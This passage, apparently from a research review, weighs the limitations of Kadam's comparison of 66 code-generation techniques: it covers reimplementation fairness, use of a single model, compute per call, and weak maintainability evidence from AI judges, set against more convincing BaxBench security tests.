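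Kadam rebuilt each technique in a common system, which makes the comparison fair but may not reproduce every technique at its best. The test of 66 techniques used a single mid-sized model, and a stronger one might make better use of criticism. The same number of calls also doesn't mean the same amount of computation. The difference probably doesn't favour best-of-n, since a call that revises a program has to include the earlier version and usually some criticism, while a fresh attempt needs neither.

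The evidence on maintainability is the weakest because Kadam had to rely mostly on complexity measures, analysers and AI judges, all of which agree poorly with human opinion in some studies. To check FrontierCode's grading, Kadam had a second judge rescore a third of the submissions and found a correlation of 0.86, but two language models can agree because they share a bias. The security results are more convincing because BaxBench attacks the finished programs, and whether an attack succeeds doesn't depend on an analyser's or judge's assessment of the code.
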